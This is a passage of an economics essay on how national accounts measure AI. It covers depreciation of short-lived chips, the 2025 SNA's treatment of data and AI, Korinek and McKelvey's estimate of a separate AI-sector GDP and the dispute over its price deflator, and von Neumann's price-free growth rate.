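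The five-year average also lags behind any acceleration. If productivity growth in the comparison industries jumped from zero to 50% a year, the allowance would be 10% in the first year and would not reach 50% until the fifth. Smoothing makes sense for ordinary data because annual productivity figures are erratic. But if research inside AI labs were doubling in speed every few months, most of the change would happen before the index began to reflect it.

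BEA also uses cost to value the software that firms write for themselves, and it bases its R&D estimates mainly on the spending that organisations report in National Science Foundation surveys. A laboratory that makes a year's discoveries in a month would report a month's spending. Real R&D would reflect the extra discoveries only to the extent that its price index fell.

Software for sale is easier to measure because its prices can be observed. For packaged software, BEA starts with a producer price index and adjusts it for changes in quality, according to Highfill and colleagues. The adjustment may still miss new features. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because publishers have added AI. If statisticians treat the higher price of a more capable program as inflation, they will understate real output.

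Faster research is more reliably reflected in GDP when a lab sells the results. If the lab puts its best model on the market, GDP includes what consumers pay for subscriptions. If it instead keeps the model to speed up its next round of research, GDP includes little beyond the cost of that research. An acceleration that begins inside a few AI labs could therefore be well under way before it affected recorded output.

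### Gross and net product

GDP is gross because accountants don't subtract the wear and obsolescence of machines, software and other assets. Net domestic product is GDP minus this depreciation and, under the 2025 SNA, minus the depletion of natural resources. The draft chapters published by the UK Statistics Authority state that value added "ought to be measured net", since depreciation is a cost of production. They also keep the gross measure because depreciation can be hard to measure and economists and governments have long used gross figures.

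The difference between GDP and net product is modest when assets last for decades but large when they lose value quickly, because most investment then only replaces obsolete assets. Suppose an economy has a GDP of 100 and depreciation of 15, so its net product is 85. It then builds AI data centres until GDP reaches 150, but its chips become obsolete so fast that depreciation rises to 60. GDP has grown by 50%, while net product has grown from 85 to 90, or about 6%.

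If a stock of assets grows steadily, a short formula gives the fraction of investment that adds to the stock. Let T be the time the stock takes to double and H the time an asset takes to lose half its value. Gross investment has to cover both growth, at a rate of ln 2 / T, and depreciation, at a rate of ln 2 / H. The fraction left after depreciation is

H / (H + T)

| An asset loses half its value in | Stock doubles every 20 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
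|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 83% | 95% |
| 1 year | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 months | 1% | 20% | 50% |

When growth is slow and assets become obsolete in three months, 99% of investment replaces obsolete assets. Very fast growth narrows the gap between gross and net investment, because the capital stock expands quickly even after the losses. Once the share of investment spent on replacement stabilizes, gross and net investment grow at the same rate. Obsolescence therefore distorts measured growth mainly while short-lived assets are replacing long-lived ones.

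Data already behave somewhat like this. BEA assumes that data assets lose a third of their value each year. According to Santiago Calderón, US organisations invested $875 billion in their own data in 2024, and depreciation of these assets came to 2.5% of GDP. That is roughly $760 billion, so most of the investment replaced data that had gone out of date.

Nobody is sure how fast AI hardware depreciates. New chips make old ones obsolete, and heat can wear chips out, but Carpinelli and colleagues point out that owners can move older chips to less demanding work. At the rental prices they found, a rack also pays for itself in about a year. They still expect frequent replacement to make the effect of data centres on net income much smaller than on gross income.

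The United Nations notes that AI software that learns from experience can improve as people use it, which may extend its life. If so, statisticians who assumed a normal rate of depreciation would subtract too much.

The one-year rule could make GDP fall when technology begins to improve faster. If firms began replacing their chips every 11 months instead of every 13, the cost of the chips would drop out of GDP. Net product would hardly change, because accountants subtract the cost of the chips either way. Net product is therefore the better guide to how much an economy can consume or add to its wealth when its equipment becomes obsolete within months.

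### What the 2025 SNA changes

Governments adopted a new edition of the SNA without a vote on 10 June 2025, through the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The new edition makes AI more visible and counts more data toward GDP.

The United Nations' draft chapter on digitalisation encourages countries to report AI as an "of which" item within computer software, which means AI is shown separately but still counted in the software total. This doesn't raise GDP, because the accounts already treated software as an asset. It would show how much of software investment is AI, provided that statisticians can distinguish AI from other software.

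The new line would cover only part of what people usually mean by AI. Robots that contain AI systems still count as equipment, as do AI chips. Data that a lab collects to train a model and could use again belongs in a separate category, but the value of the AI can include the cost of a database that is useful only for that model.

The item records assets, so it also excludes services from AI. During the consultation on the draft, one respondent said that the section on AI neither mentioned nor explained AI services. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposed adding "including artificial intelligence computing services" to the section on cloud computing.

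The 2025 SNA's new treatment of data affects GDP. The 2008 edition counted a database as an asset if a firm built it to sell, but as an expense if the firm built it for its own use. The 2025 edition counts both as investment if the data will be used for more than a year. Recent browsing records used to target advertisements usually have a shorter life, so they remain an intermediate input.

BEA's experimental estimates put investment in own-account data at $205 billion in 1997 and $875 billion in 2024. Including it in GDP raises average US growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year, enough for an economy growing by 2% a year to double in 34 years instead of 35. The effect is small because data investment is only about 3% of GDP and has grown a little over two points a year faster than the rest of the economy. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.07 points.

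*The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) finds that counting data as a capital asset raises the contribution of IT-related capital to past GDP growth by about a third. BEA's summary of this research, *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, reports that the change slightly lowers measured productivity growth for the whole economy. Some of the growth previously attributed to efficiency was the return on data, which statisticians had not counted as an asset.

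The United Nations aims for countries to apply the new rules in 2029–2030. Until then, official GDP in the United States and the United Kingdom will still follow the 2008 edition, which doesn't mention AI.

### Official accounts for AI

Statistical offices can build a satellite account for AI without waiting for the new rules. The account would gather transactions from across the standard industries in one place. BEA already has such accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation and the marine economy. In its digital economy account, BEA put that sector at 10% of US GDP in 2022.

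Highfill and colleagues explain that to build an account for AI, BEA would list the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and trace that output to the industries that produced it. The second step is the hardest. BEA's tables have no entry for any product that is only AI, though they are detailed enough to list three kinds of powered circular saw blade separately. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips, and official surveys have not consistently covered AI research. A National Science Foundation survey covered it in 2019, when 2,590 US companies reported spending on it.

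BEA might have to fill these gaps with private data or the published accounts of companies such as Nvidia. In a 2026 policy brief, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak add that agencies would probably need private sources for AI prices too, and that the choice of prices could substantially affect measured growth, especially for chips and servers. They leave open whether the account should include data centre construction.

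In a June 2026 blog post, BEA's director promised "groundbreaking experimental statistics" on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, and mentioned data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use among the activities that contribute to it (Arora 2026).

BEA does not appear to have published those figures by early December 2026. The research papers on BEA's *Digital Economy* page include several on AI, but no AI account. BEA still says it plans to release the figures in 2026, though under a new name. On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the promised statistics are now to cover the "American SI economy".

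An official account of this kind would show how fast the recorded AI sector is growing. Because it would use the same concepts as GDP, it would still value in-house models at cost and leave out most of the benefit of free chatbots. Korinek and McKelvey go further and propose a separate GDP for the AI sector with its own quality-adjusted prices.

The UK is at an earlier stage. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, sets out a plan for an account that follows national accounts principles. ONS has identified the product categories it considers relevant to AI and explained its choices. It has not yet resolved problems of definition and data, or how to determine which country's output a given AI service belongs to. A British firm might use an American company's model on servers in Ireland. The firm's spending on the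 service is fairly easy to track, but it is hard to establish where the production took place because the cloud operator can move the work to a data centre in another country, such as Finland, at any time.

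## A separate GDP for the AI sector

Official accounts for AI are still in preparation, but two economists have published their own. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates what the US AI sector produced from 2023 to 2025, treating the sector as if it were a country with its own GDP. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and also works for the AI company Anthropic, but he did this research separately from that job. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

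By one estimate, AI GDP grew about 2.4-fold a year in dollars and 27-fold a year in real terms. Most of the difference comes from the estimated rate at which AI of a given quality is getting cheaper, and newer price data have put that rate in doubt.

### From electricity to dollars

No statistical office records how much computing AI companies do, so Korinek and McKelvey start with electricity. Because a chip of a given type draws a known amount of power, one can use the energy consumed by the chips in AI data centres to estimate how long they ran.

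1. They take projections of the electricity that AI data centres use from the research firm SemiAnalysis.
2. They divide it among types of chip, using data on which chips the data centres have installed and how much power each type draws. This gives the number of hours that each type worked.
3. They multiply those hours by the hourly rent for each type of chip. They use the lowest contract rate available, because large buyers tend to sign long private contracts, and keep it the same in every year.

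The result is what it would have cost to rent the computing, even if the company that used it owns the chips. The chip-hours also measure physical computing, which Korinek and McKelvey express as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| | Spending on compute | Physical compute, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million |
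| Growth per year | about 144% | about 213% |

Physical compute grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work for each dollar of rent.

As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimate worldwide spending from chip sales. That method gives growth of 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. They think the two methods agree, allowing for the difference in geography, though the match is much closer for 2025 than for 2024.

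Spending at the leading labs has kept growing quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that it is quadrupling every year while OpenAI's is tripling. The sector as a whole may be growing more slowly, because the leading labs may be taking a larger share of it.

Korinek and McKelvey then have to divide the computing between inference and training (including other research and development). Almost no data exist on this, so they assume an equal split, based on anecdotal accounts.

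### How much more a dollar buys

The inference price data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and matched the models to their scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Sellers quote prices per million tokens. A token is roughly a fragment of a word.

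Korinek and McKelvey group the models into tiers by score and track the price of the cheapest model in each tier. They combine the tiers into a monthly chained Fisher index. A new top tier enters the index a month after it appears, so its arrival doesn't count as a change in price.

On this index, the price of a token at a fixed level of capability falls by 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens as it did a year earlier. But models' answers to benchmark questions have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year. A dollar therefore buys 35 / 2.2, or about 16, times as many answers, so the price of an answer falls by 94% a year.

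For training, Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Each unit of computing therefore does nearly three times as much training as it did a year earlier.

The growth factors for 2024 are then

inference: 2.45 (spending) × 15.9 (answers per dollar) = 39

training: 3.12 (physical compute) × 2.83 (better algorithms) = 8.8

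Korinek and McKelvey average the two to get 23.9-fold growth in AI production, or 2,290%. Their figure for 2025 is 2,271%. A simple average of growth factors amounts to a Laspeyres index, which tilts the result towards the faster-growing half. A Fisher index of the same two numbers gives 18.5-fold growth, or about 1,750%. This raises the doubling time only slightly, from 2.6 months to 2.8.

### The AI island

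To get from AI production to AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all data centres and AI labs are on an island that imports its labour and electricity from the human economy. The island's GDP is the value of its final products minus the value of its imported inputs.

The AI sector's final products are the AI services it exports to the human economy and its investment in its own models. Korinek and McKelvey value the investment at the cost of the computing used for training. They value the services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing used for inference, because customers also pay for the model and the software that delivers it.

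When the AI sector is treated as a separate economy, labs' use of their own AI tools in research doesn't count as an export, because nothing leaves the sector. New chips have no direct effect on AI GDP either, because the sector imports them and the import cancels out the investment. They raise AI GDP later, when they start to produce computing.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
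| Training compute | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Less labour for AI services | −1.9 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| Less data centre labour | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The 2025 total is similar to the revenue of US scheduled airlines and less than 1% of US GDP. The labour figures are rough. For example, Korinek and McKelvey set the labour for AI services at 10% of inference compute, by loose analogy with consumer web companies.

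AI GDP mostly consists of economic activity that the ordinary accounts already record. If a software firm pays $25 for an AI code generator, the payment is an export in the AI sector's accounts and an import in the human economy's, so separating the two doesn't raise their combined GDP. Free services are an exception because Korinek and McKelvey calculate AI GDP from computing rather than sales, so a free chatbot adds to it even if the supplier earns nothing.

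Like ordinary GDP, the measure is also gross, so it includes the full rental value of the chips.

To calculate real AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey use a chained Fisher index with a separate deflator for each component. Their result for 2024 is growth of 2,600%, or 27-fold. One can reproduce it by weighting each component's growth, in logarithms, by its share of AI GDP. AI services are 66% of the total, training is 44%, and imported inputs are minus 10%:

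0.66 × ln 39 + 0.44 × ln 8.8 − 0.10 × ln 2.5 = 3.29

and e^3.29 is about 27. Most of the growth comes from the first term, and so from the 94% fall in the price of an answer.

Real AI GDP grows faster than AI production because GDP subtracts imported inputs, which grow more slowly. If output grows 24-fold while inputs grow only 2.5-fold, the difference between them grows more than 24-fold. The markup on AI services also gives more weight to inference, which grows faster than training.

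### One sector, three doubling times

| Measure of the US AI sector | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal AI GDP | 2.4-fold | 9 months |
| Physical compute | 3.1-fold | 7 months |
| Real AI GDP | 27-fold | 2.5 months |

All three doubling times describe the same data centres over the same two years. Nominal AI GDP is the sector's value at current prices. Physical compute is close to a measure of one good, like tonnes of steel, so it needs no prices. Real AI GDP is the only one meant to measure what the computing produced, and it depends most on judgement.

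The assumed split between training and inference has a limited effect on the estimates. If inference used a third of the computing, nominal AI GDP in 2025 would be $236 billion, and real AI GDP would grow 20-fold a year and double every 2.8 months. If inference used two-thirds, the figures would be $265 billion, 35-fold and 2.3 months.

### Why AI is not a $31 trillion sector

Korinek and McKelvey also express real AI GDP in 2023 dollars. By this measure, it was $31 trillion in 2025, close to the GDP of the entire United States. The figure depends on the reference year, and the same series in 2025 dollars gives a different value.

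| AI GDP | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the prices of each year | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| In 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31 trillion |
| In 2025 dollars | $0.3 billion | $9 billion | $251 billion |

The last two rows show identical growth, but in one AI has become as large as the US economy, while in the other it has grown from a tiny industry in 2023 to a fairly small one now. Neither row gives AI's share of the economy, because chained dollars don't add up across sectors. The table's first row does, because money spent on AI in a given year could have bought other things at that year's prices.

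The $31 trillion is so large because, by Korinek and McKelvey's deflator, an answer cost about 250 times as much in 2023 as in 2025. At the old price, customers would have bought far fewer answers. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider cuts the price of a model by 1%, customers buy slightly more than 1% more of it, so their spending barely changes. Some of those customers switch from other sellers, so a price cut across the whole market would raise sales by less. These are short-run estimates, and nobody knows whether they hold for a 250-fold price change, but they give no reason to think people would have spent trillions of dollars on AI at 2023 prices.

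If nominal AI GDP kept growing at its 2023–2025 rate, it would take more than five years from 2025 to reach $31 trillion.

### Newer evidence on AI prices

The most thorough test of the inference deflator so far is by Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, who combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu first estimated a single capability score θ for each model. The index then comes from a hedonic regression,

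log price = α + βθ + δ

where β is how much more a more capable model costs, and δ, which has a separate value for each month, shows how prices change when capability stays the same.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price per token rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. The models on sale also became much more capable, an improvement worth 0.58 a year at the market price of capability. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or 40%. The 95% interval for this decline runs from 10% to 59%, well below the 97% annual decline that Korinek and McKelvey found for tokens.

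Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, taking into account the tokens that models use. Zhu, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The OECD's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that its quality-adjusted price index, which covers other types of model as well as text models, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 59% a year.

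The table shows what real AI GDP growth would have been in 2024 at each rate of price decline if the rest of Korinek and McKelvey's calculation stayed the same.

| Source of the price decline | Fall per year | Real AI GDP growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 27-fold | 2.5 months |
| Emberson and Roodman | 92% | 23-fold | 2.6 months |
| Epoch AI | 80–90% | 13- to 20-fold | 2.8–3.3 months |
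| OECD | 59% | 8-fold | 4.1 months |
| Zhu | 40% | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| No fall in price | 0% | 4-fold | 5.7 months |

The higher estimates track the lowest price for a given level of performance, while the OECD and Zhu track prices across the market. The estimates also cover different periods, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the OECD's index covers much of the same period as Korinek and McKelvey's. Even if the price of AI services didn't fall, real AI GDP would more than quadruple in a year, because training has a separate deflator.

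### Who buys the cheapest model?

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. But the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat in 2025, at about $1 per million tokens of input and $2 to $4 per million tokens of output. Customers were moving to better models instead of buying the same quality for less.

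Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the quality-adjusted price that customers paid. Over 2025, the benchmark score of the model behind the median token rose from 30 to 44. Across models, each extra point went with a 3.9% higher price, so 14 extra points would go with a price a little over 70% higher. If the price customers paid stayed the same, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 42%, close to Zhu's 40%.

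Many customers don't buy the cheapest model with a given score. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, in which case Korinek and McKelvey's index compares different goods and exaggerates the fall in price. Or customers may be paying extra for a familiar brand, privacy or support. Either way, the index measures the savings available to a customer who always bought the cheapest model with a given score, and most customers saved less than that.

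Cheap and expensive models also have different price trends. Developers paid $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2026 a model at least as good cost ten cents per million. But *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that flagship prices have not followed the same exponential decline, because models that reason at length carry an average price premium of 31.5 times.

Some of Zhu's evidence supports the faster decline. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, an index weighted by the number of tokens fell by 95% a year, against 86% without weights. The sample comes from a single marketplace, though, and Zhu doesn't use it to correct the main estimate. Following the cheapest model doesn't always produce a steep fall. In Zhu's full data, the lowest price among models with above-median capability fell by only 37% a year.

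Korinek and McKelvey reduce their estimate of progress because answers have generally become longer, but this adjustment could be too large or too small. Newer models can need fewer tokens to reach the same score. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI reports that getting about 27% right took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task over time but could not tell whether it had fallen, partly because all the token counts came from the summer of 2026.

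### The precedent of computer chips

Korinek and McKelvey admit that their deflator is aggressive by official standards. Statistical agencies treat price falls of 20–30% a year as outliers, even in fast-moving technology sectors. But official price indexes have missed rapid improvement before. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports a hedonic index for microprocessors that fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official US producer price index for them fell by 8% a year. If sales revenue had stayed flat, real output would have grown 17-fold over those five years by the first index and 1.5-fold by the second.

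The official index used matched models, meaning it tracked each chip's price over time. During the 2000s, Intel began keeping a chip's posted price much steadier over its life. Buyers still got more for their money, but the improvement came from new chips, which an index that compares each chip only with itself can't measure.

AI companies usually keep a closed model at its launch price and often charge about the same for its replacement. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had nearly identical prices. A matched-model index of Zhu's data falls by only 7% a year, and it misses the price drops in months when cheap new models arrive. February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline in Zhu's hedonic index, and much of the September fall came from OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini.

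So a statistical office that used matched models for AI would probably badly understate real output. That is a good reason for hedonic adjustment, but it doesn't support any particular rate of price decline, and Zhu's hedonic rate is far slower than Korinek and McKelvey's.

Growth like this can have little effect on GDP when prices fall almost as fast as output rises, as in Jones's example of transistors. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called immiserizing growth, in which a country exports more and more but the price of its exports collapses.

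### What a benchmark point is worth

Each of these price indexes defines equal quality by benchmark scores. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) makes the main published objection to the growth figures, which is that speed and power may be very valuable to users up to a point and much less valuable beyond it, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean an equal rise in value to users.

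Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people often use powerful models for simple tasks, or use AI where it brings only a marginal benefit. They also note that people may get far more from AI than they pay for it, as with many other digital services. AI GDP could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to benefits.

Benchmark points also may not represent equal improvements. Demirer and colleagues warn that going from 20 to 21 on their index may differ in difficulty or usefulness from going from 60 to 61. Korinek and McKelvey's tiers partly avoid this problem because they compare models with similar scores and don't require an estimate of how much better one tier is than another. A hedonic index does require such an estimate, since it puts a price on each step up in capability.

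Zhu tested how much this matters. The capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones. Six of them worked differently for models released in different years, as would happen if some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between them. The estimated price decline fell from between 0.51 and 0.89 a year in logarithms, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the scores, to between 0.34 and 0.38. Estimates of how fast prices are falling can therefore differ by a factor of two even when the ranking of models barely changes.

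### Assumed margins and imputed sales

Korinek and McKelvey estimate sales of AI services from the cost of computing, but they take the deflator from the prices that customers pay. This works only if the markup over cost stays about the same. If the markup had fallen from 1.5 to 1.2 in one year, part of the fall in prices would have come from lower profit margins. Sales would then have grown only twofold, and inference output 31-fold instead of 39-fold. Even that large a change in the markup affects the estimate much less than the choice of price index does.

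*Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* examines whether falling chip prices reflected changes in Intel's profit margins when Intel dominated the market. It attributes nearly all of the speed-up in price declines after 1995 to faster improvements in quality. That is mildly reassuring for AI, though young AI companies competing for customers may change their margins more than Intel did.

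The level of sales is also uncertain. Korinek and McKelvey's method gives an estimate of $164 billion for AI services in the United States in 2025. In the Excess Returns interview *Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue*, Azhar, an analyst, put spending on generative AI in the world outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026.

The two figures measure different things. Korinek and McKelvey include free services, and their method also counts computing that technology companies use in their own products, which could be a large amount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing and divide it among frontier AI, cloud services and other internal uses. Nominal AI GDP is therefore better evidence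 of how much computing the sector does than of how much customers pay for it.

### The effect on US GDP

AI services are mostly an intermediate input, so their growth would not translate directly into US GDP growth even if it were measured with a correct deflator. Korinek and McKelvey estimate, as an upper bound, that the improvement in quality would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed straight into final output.

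Even that bound may be too high. With US GDP at about $28 trillion in 2023, $29 trillion in 2024 and $31 trillion in 2025, the published figures for AI services equal 0.10%, 0.23% and 0.53% of GDP. If AI services grow 39-fold in a year, an index with frequent links would multiply their average share in each pair of years by ln 39, which adds 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2024 and 1.4 in 2025. A single annual Fisher link gives 2.0 and 4.6 points, close to the published bound, but annual links exaggerate the effect of a good that grows this fast. With Zhu's 40% price decline, the contribution in 2025 would be about half a point.

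Earlier researchers asked whether unmeasured gains from the internet could explain the slowdown in productivity growth, and concluded that the gains were real but too small. Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion and do not claim that official figures are badly wrong today. The newsletter Import AI covered their work in *AI oversight is difficult*. One reader objected that GDP already includes consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and asked what AI adds that isn't in one of them. In nominal terms, it adds very little apart from free services. The disagreement is almost entirely about how much real output the measured dollars represent.

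The reader also argued that GDP is a trailing indicator and was never meant to give early warning. Korinek and McKelvey largely agree, and offer AI GDP as an early signal. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of their work, likewise treats the growth figures as signs of productive capacity rather than growth in GDP or welfare in the usual sense.

### If AI replaces labour

Korinek and McKelvey build a new measure mainly because AI may not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Better chips made workers more productive, and free websites entertained people in their spare time. The benefits of both depended on human work or attention, which limited how large they could become and therefore how much of them GDP could miss. If AI can do the work itself, that limit weakens, first for cognitive work and later, with capable robots, for physical work.

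Korinek and McKelvey also expect prices to behave differently once AI can do a whole job. At present a new model competes mainly with older models, so the price of a given capability keeps falling. When AI can do a whole job, customers may compare its price with a worker's wage. The price might then fall more slowly, or even rise, and growth in AI output would turn into growth in spending. They see early signs of this in rising computing prices and businesses' fast-growing use of AI tools. Zhu's index also stopped falling between January and July 2026, but seven months is too short to show a change in trend.

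The argument holds only if computing stays scarce. A seller can charge close to a worker's wage only if competitors can't offer the same service for much less. Competition between sellers of AI can be intense, and Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 companies were selling access to some open models. If there is enough computing to meet demand, competition should push the price towards the cost of running the model, however much the worker used to earn. The limit on AI's benefits would also remain if some essential tasks still needed people, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model.

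If the argument is right, ordinary statistics should start to capture AI's growth better. When prices stop falling, spending grows as fast as output, so the increase is visible without a special deflator. Korinek and McKelvey warn that the change could come suddenly. Finance ministries that rely on income and payroll taxes might have planned ten years of revenue using figures in which AI looked small, and central banks might have set interest rates for a slow-growing economy. Tracking physical compute would give them some warning without relying on the disputed price indexes.

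## A growth rate that needs no prices

Measuring growth in physical compute avoids the dispute over AI prices because compute is close to a single good. Measuring growth in an economy with many goods can avoid it too, if all the goods grow at the same rate. Real growth is Σ sg, where g is each good's growth rate and s is its share of spending. The shares add up to one, so if every good has the same g, the sum equals g whatever the shares are.

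If every quantity doubles, the Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and Törnqvist indexes all double too, whether statisticians link them weekly or once a year. Trammell's remark to Epoch AI, that real GDP is not a quantity, doesn't apply to such an economy.

When goods grow at different rates, their average growth rate depends on the weights, but it always lies between the slowest and fastest rates. The choice of index hardly matters if every good doubles in 11 to 13 months, but it matters enormously if AI services double monthly while the number of haircuts stays the same.

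### Von Neumann's expanding economy

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first presented at Princeton in 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow when all its goods grow at the same rate. His economy consists of processes that turn some goods into others over a fixed period. Farming, for example, turns seed, fuel and a tractor into wheat and a tractor that is one year older. Because the older tractor counts as a separate good, the model can account for wear without a depreciation rate.

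Let aᵢⱼ be the amount of good j that process i uses when it runs at unit scale, bᵢⱼ the amount it produces, and xᵢ the scale at which it actually runs. If the whole economy expands by a factor α each period, "without change of structure", then for every good j

α Σ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢⱼxᵢ

The left side is what the next, larger round of production will use, and the right side is what the current round produces. The largest α that satisfies this condition for every good, with the best choice of scales, is the largest factor by which the economy can expand in one period. The logarithm of this α, divided by the length of the period, is the von Neumann growth rate.

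The condition contains no prices. Von Neumann does calculate prices, but they are results of the model. Goods in surplus are free, processes that would lose money stop, and the rest earn just enough to pay interest. He proved that the interest rate then equals the growth rate.

The model also assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that people reinvest everything beyond the workers' necessities. In *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, Zalai (2004) describes the model as an abstract metaphor for a real economy. Zalai also quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who thought von Neumann's paper had been tremendously influential despite being "not very good economics".

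The assumption about labour is especially unrealistic for people, whose numbers don't rise just because factories need more workers. It suits robots much better, because factories can build as many as they need, and a robot's necessities are electricity and spare parts.

### An economy of machines and energy

A small example shows how the growth rate follows from physical requirements. Making one machine a year requires half a machine in place and one unit of energy. Producing one unit of energy a year requires a quarter of a machine in place. Machines never wear out, and their owners add every new machine to the stock.

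1. Each new machine uses one unit of energy, so the economy produces equal numbers of machines and units of energy.
2. For every machine it makes per year, it needs 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of a machine in place.
3. A stock of 3/4 of a machine therefore grows by one machine a year, which is a rate of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 a year.

The doubling time is ln 2 / 1.33 = 0.52 years, or about six months. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 1.23.

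The 3/4 is also the time, in years, that the economy would take at its current pace to produce as many machines as it already has. It doubles sooner because the new machines start producing too. To double every two weeks, as in some of Hanson's estimates, an economy would need a pace of production that would match its existing stock of capital in about 20 days.

Changing the units makes no difference. If people measure energy in units a thousand times smaller, a machine takes 1,000 of them, and each requires 1/4,000 of a machine in place. The energy for one machine still requires a quarter of a machine.

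The growth rate also stays the same if people record everything in dollars. The table shows this for a machine price of $1,000 and three different energy prices.

| Price of a unit of energy | Machines in place to make $1 of machines a year | Energy used per $1 of machines | Machines in place to produce $1 of energy a year | Total machines in place per $1 of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $25.00 | $0.75 |
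| $100 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $0.75 |
| $400 | $0.50 | $0.40 | $0.625 | $0.75 |

The last column is the first dollar figure plus the product of the other two. When energy is more expensive, a dollar's worth of machines uses more dollars of energy, but each dollar of energy requires correspondingly fewer machines, so the product stays the same.

Von Neumann's theory also gives an equilibrium price for energy in this economy, which is a third of the price of a machine. At that price, both activities earn 133% a year, the same as the growth rate.

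### The same calculation with many industries

For a real economy, the data come from input-output tables. Let x be the list of all industries' yearly outputs. Three tables give the requirements per unit of output: A for intermediate inputs, D for replacing worn-out capital, and K for the capital in place. If nobody consumes anything and there is no trade, output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + K × (growth in x per year)

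If every industry grows at the rate g, the last term is gKx, and the equation becomes

gKx = (I − A − D)x

where I is the table that leaves x as it is. This is an eigenvalue problem, meaning that one has to find both a number g and a mixture of outputs x that keeps its proportions as it grows. A theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees that, for a productive economy whose industries all depend on each other, exactly one growth rate goes with a mixture in which every output is positive. That is the von Neumann growth rate.

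Prices don't affect the growth rate g. Let P be a table that multiplies the quantity of each good by its price. In dollars, the list of outputs x becomes Px, and the requirements A, D and K become PAP⁻¹, PDP⁻¹ and PKP⁻¹. Multiplying the equation above by P gives the same equation for the dollar tables, with the same g. Measuring in dollars only gives expensive goods a larger share of the mixture.

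The result is exact only if each row of the tables contains one uniform good and every buyer pays the same price for it. Real tables combine many products in each row, and prices determine how much each product counts. Estimates of the capital in place also depend on price indexes, which statisticians use to estimate what old equipment would cost today. Calculations from real data therefore depend somewhat on prices, though much less than GDP does.

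### Binder's estimate for the United States

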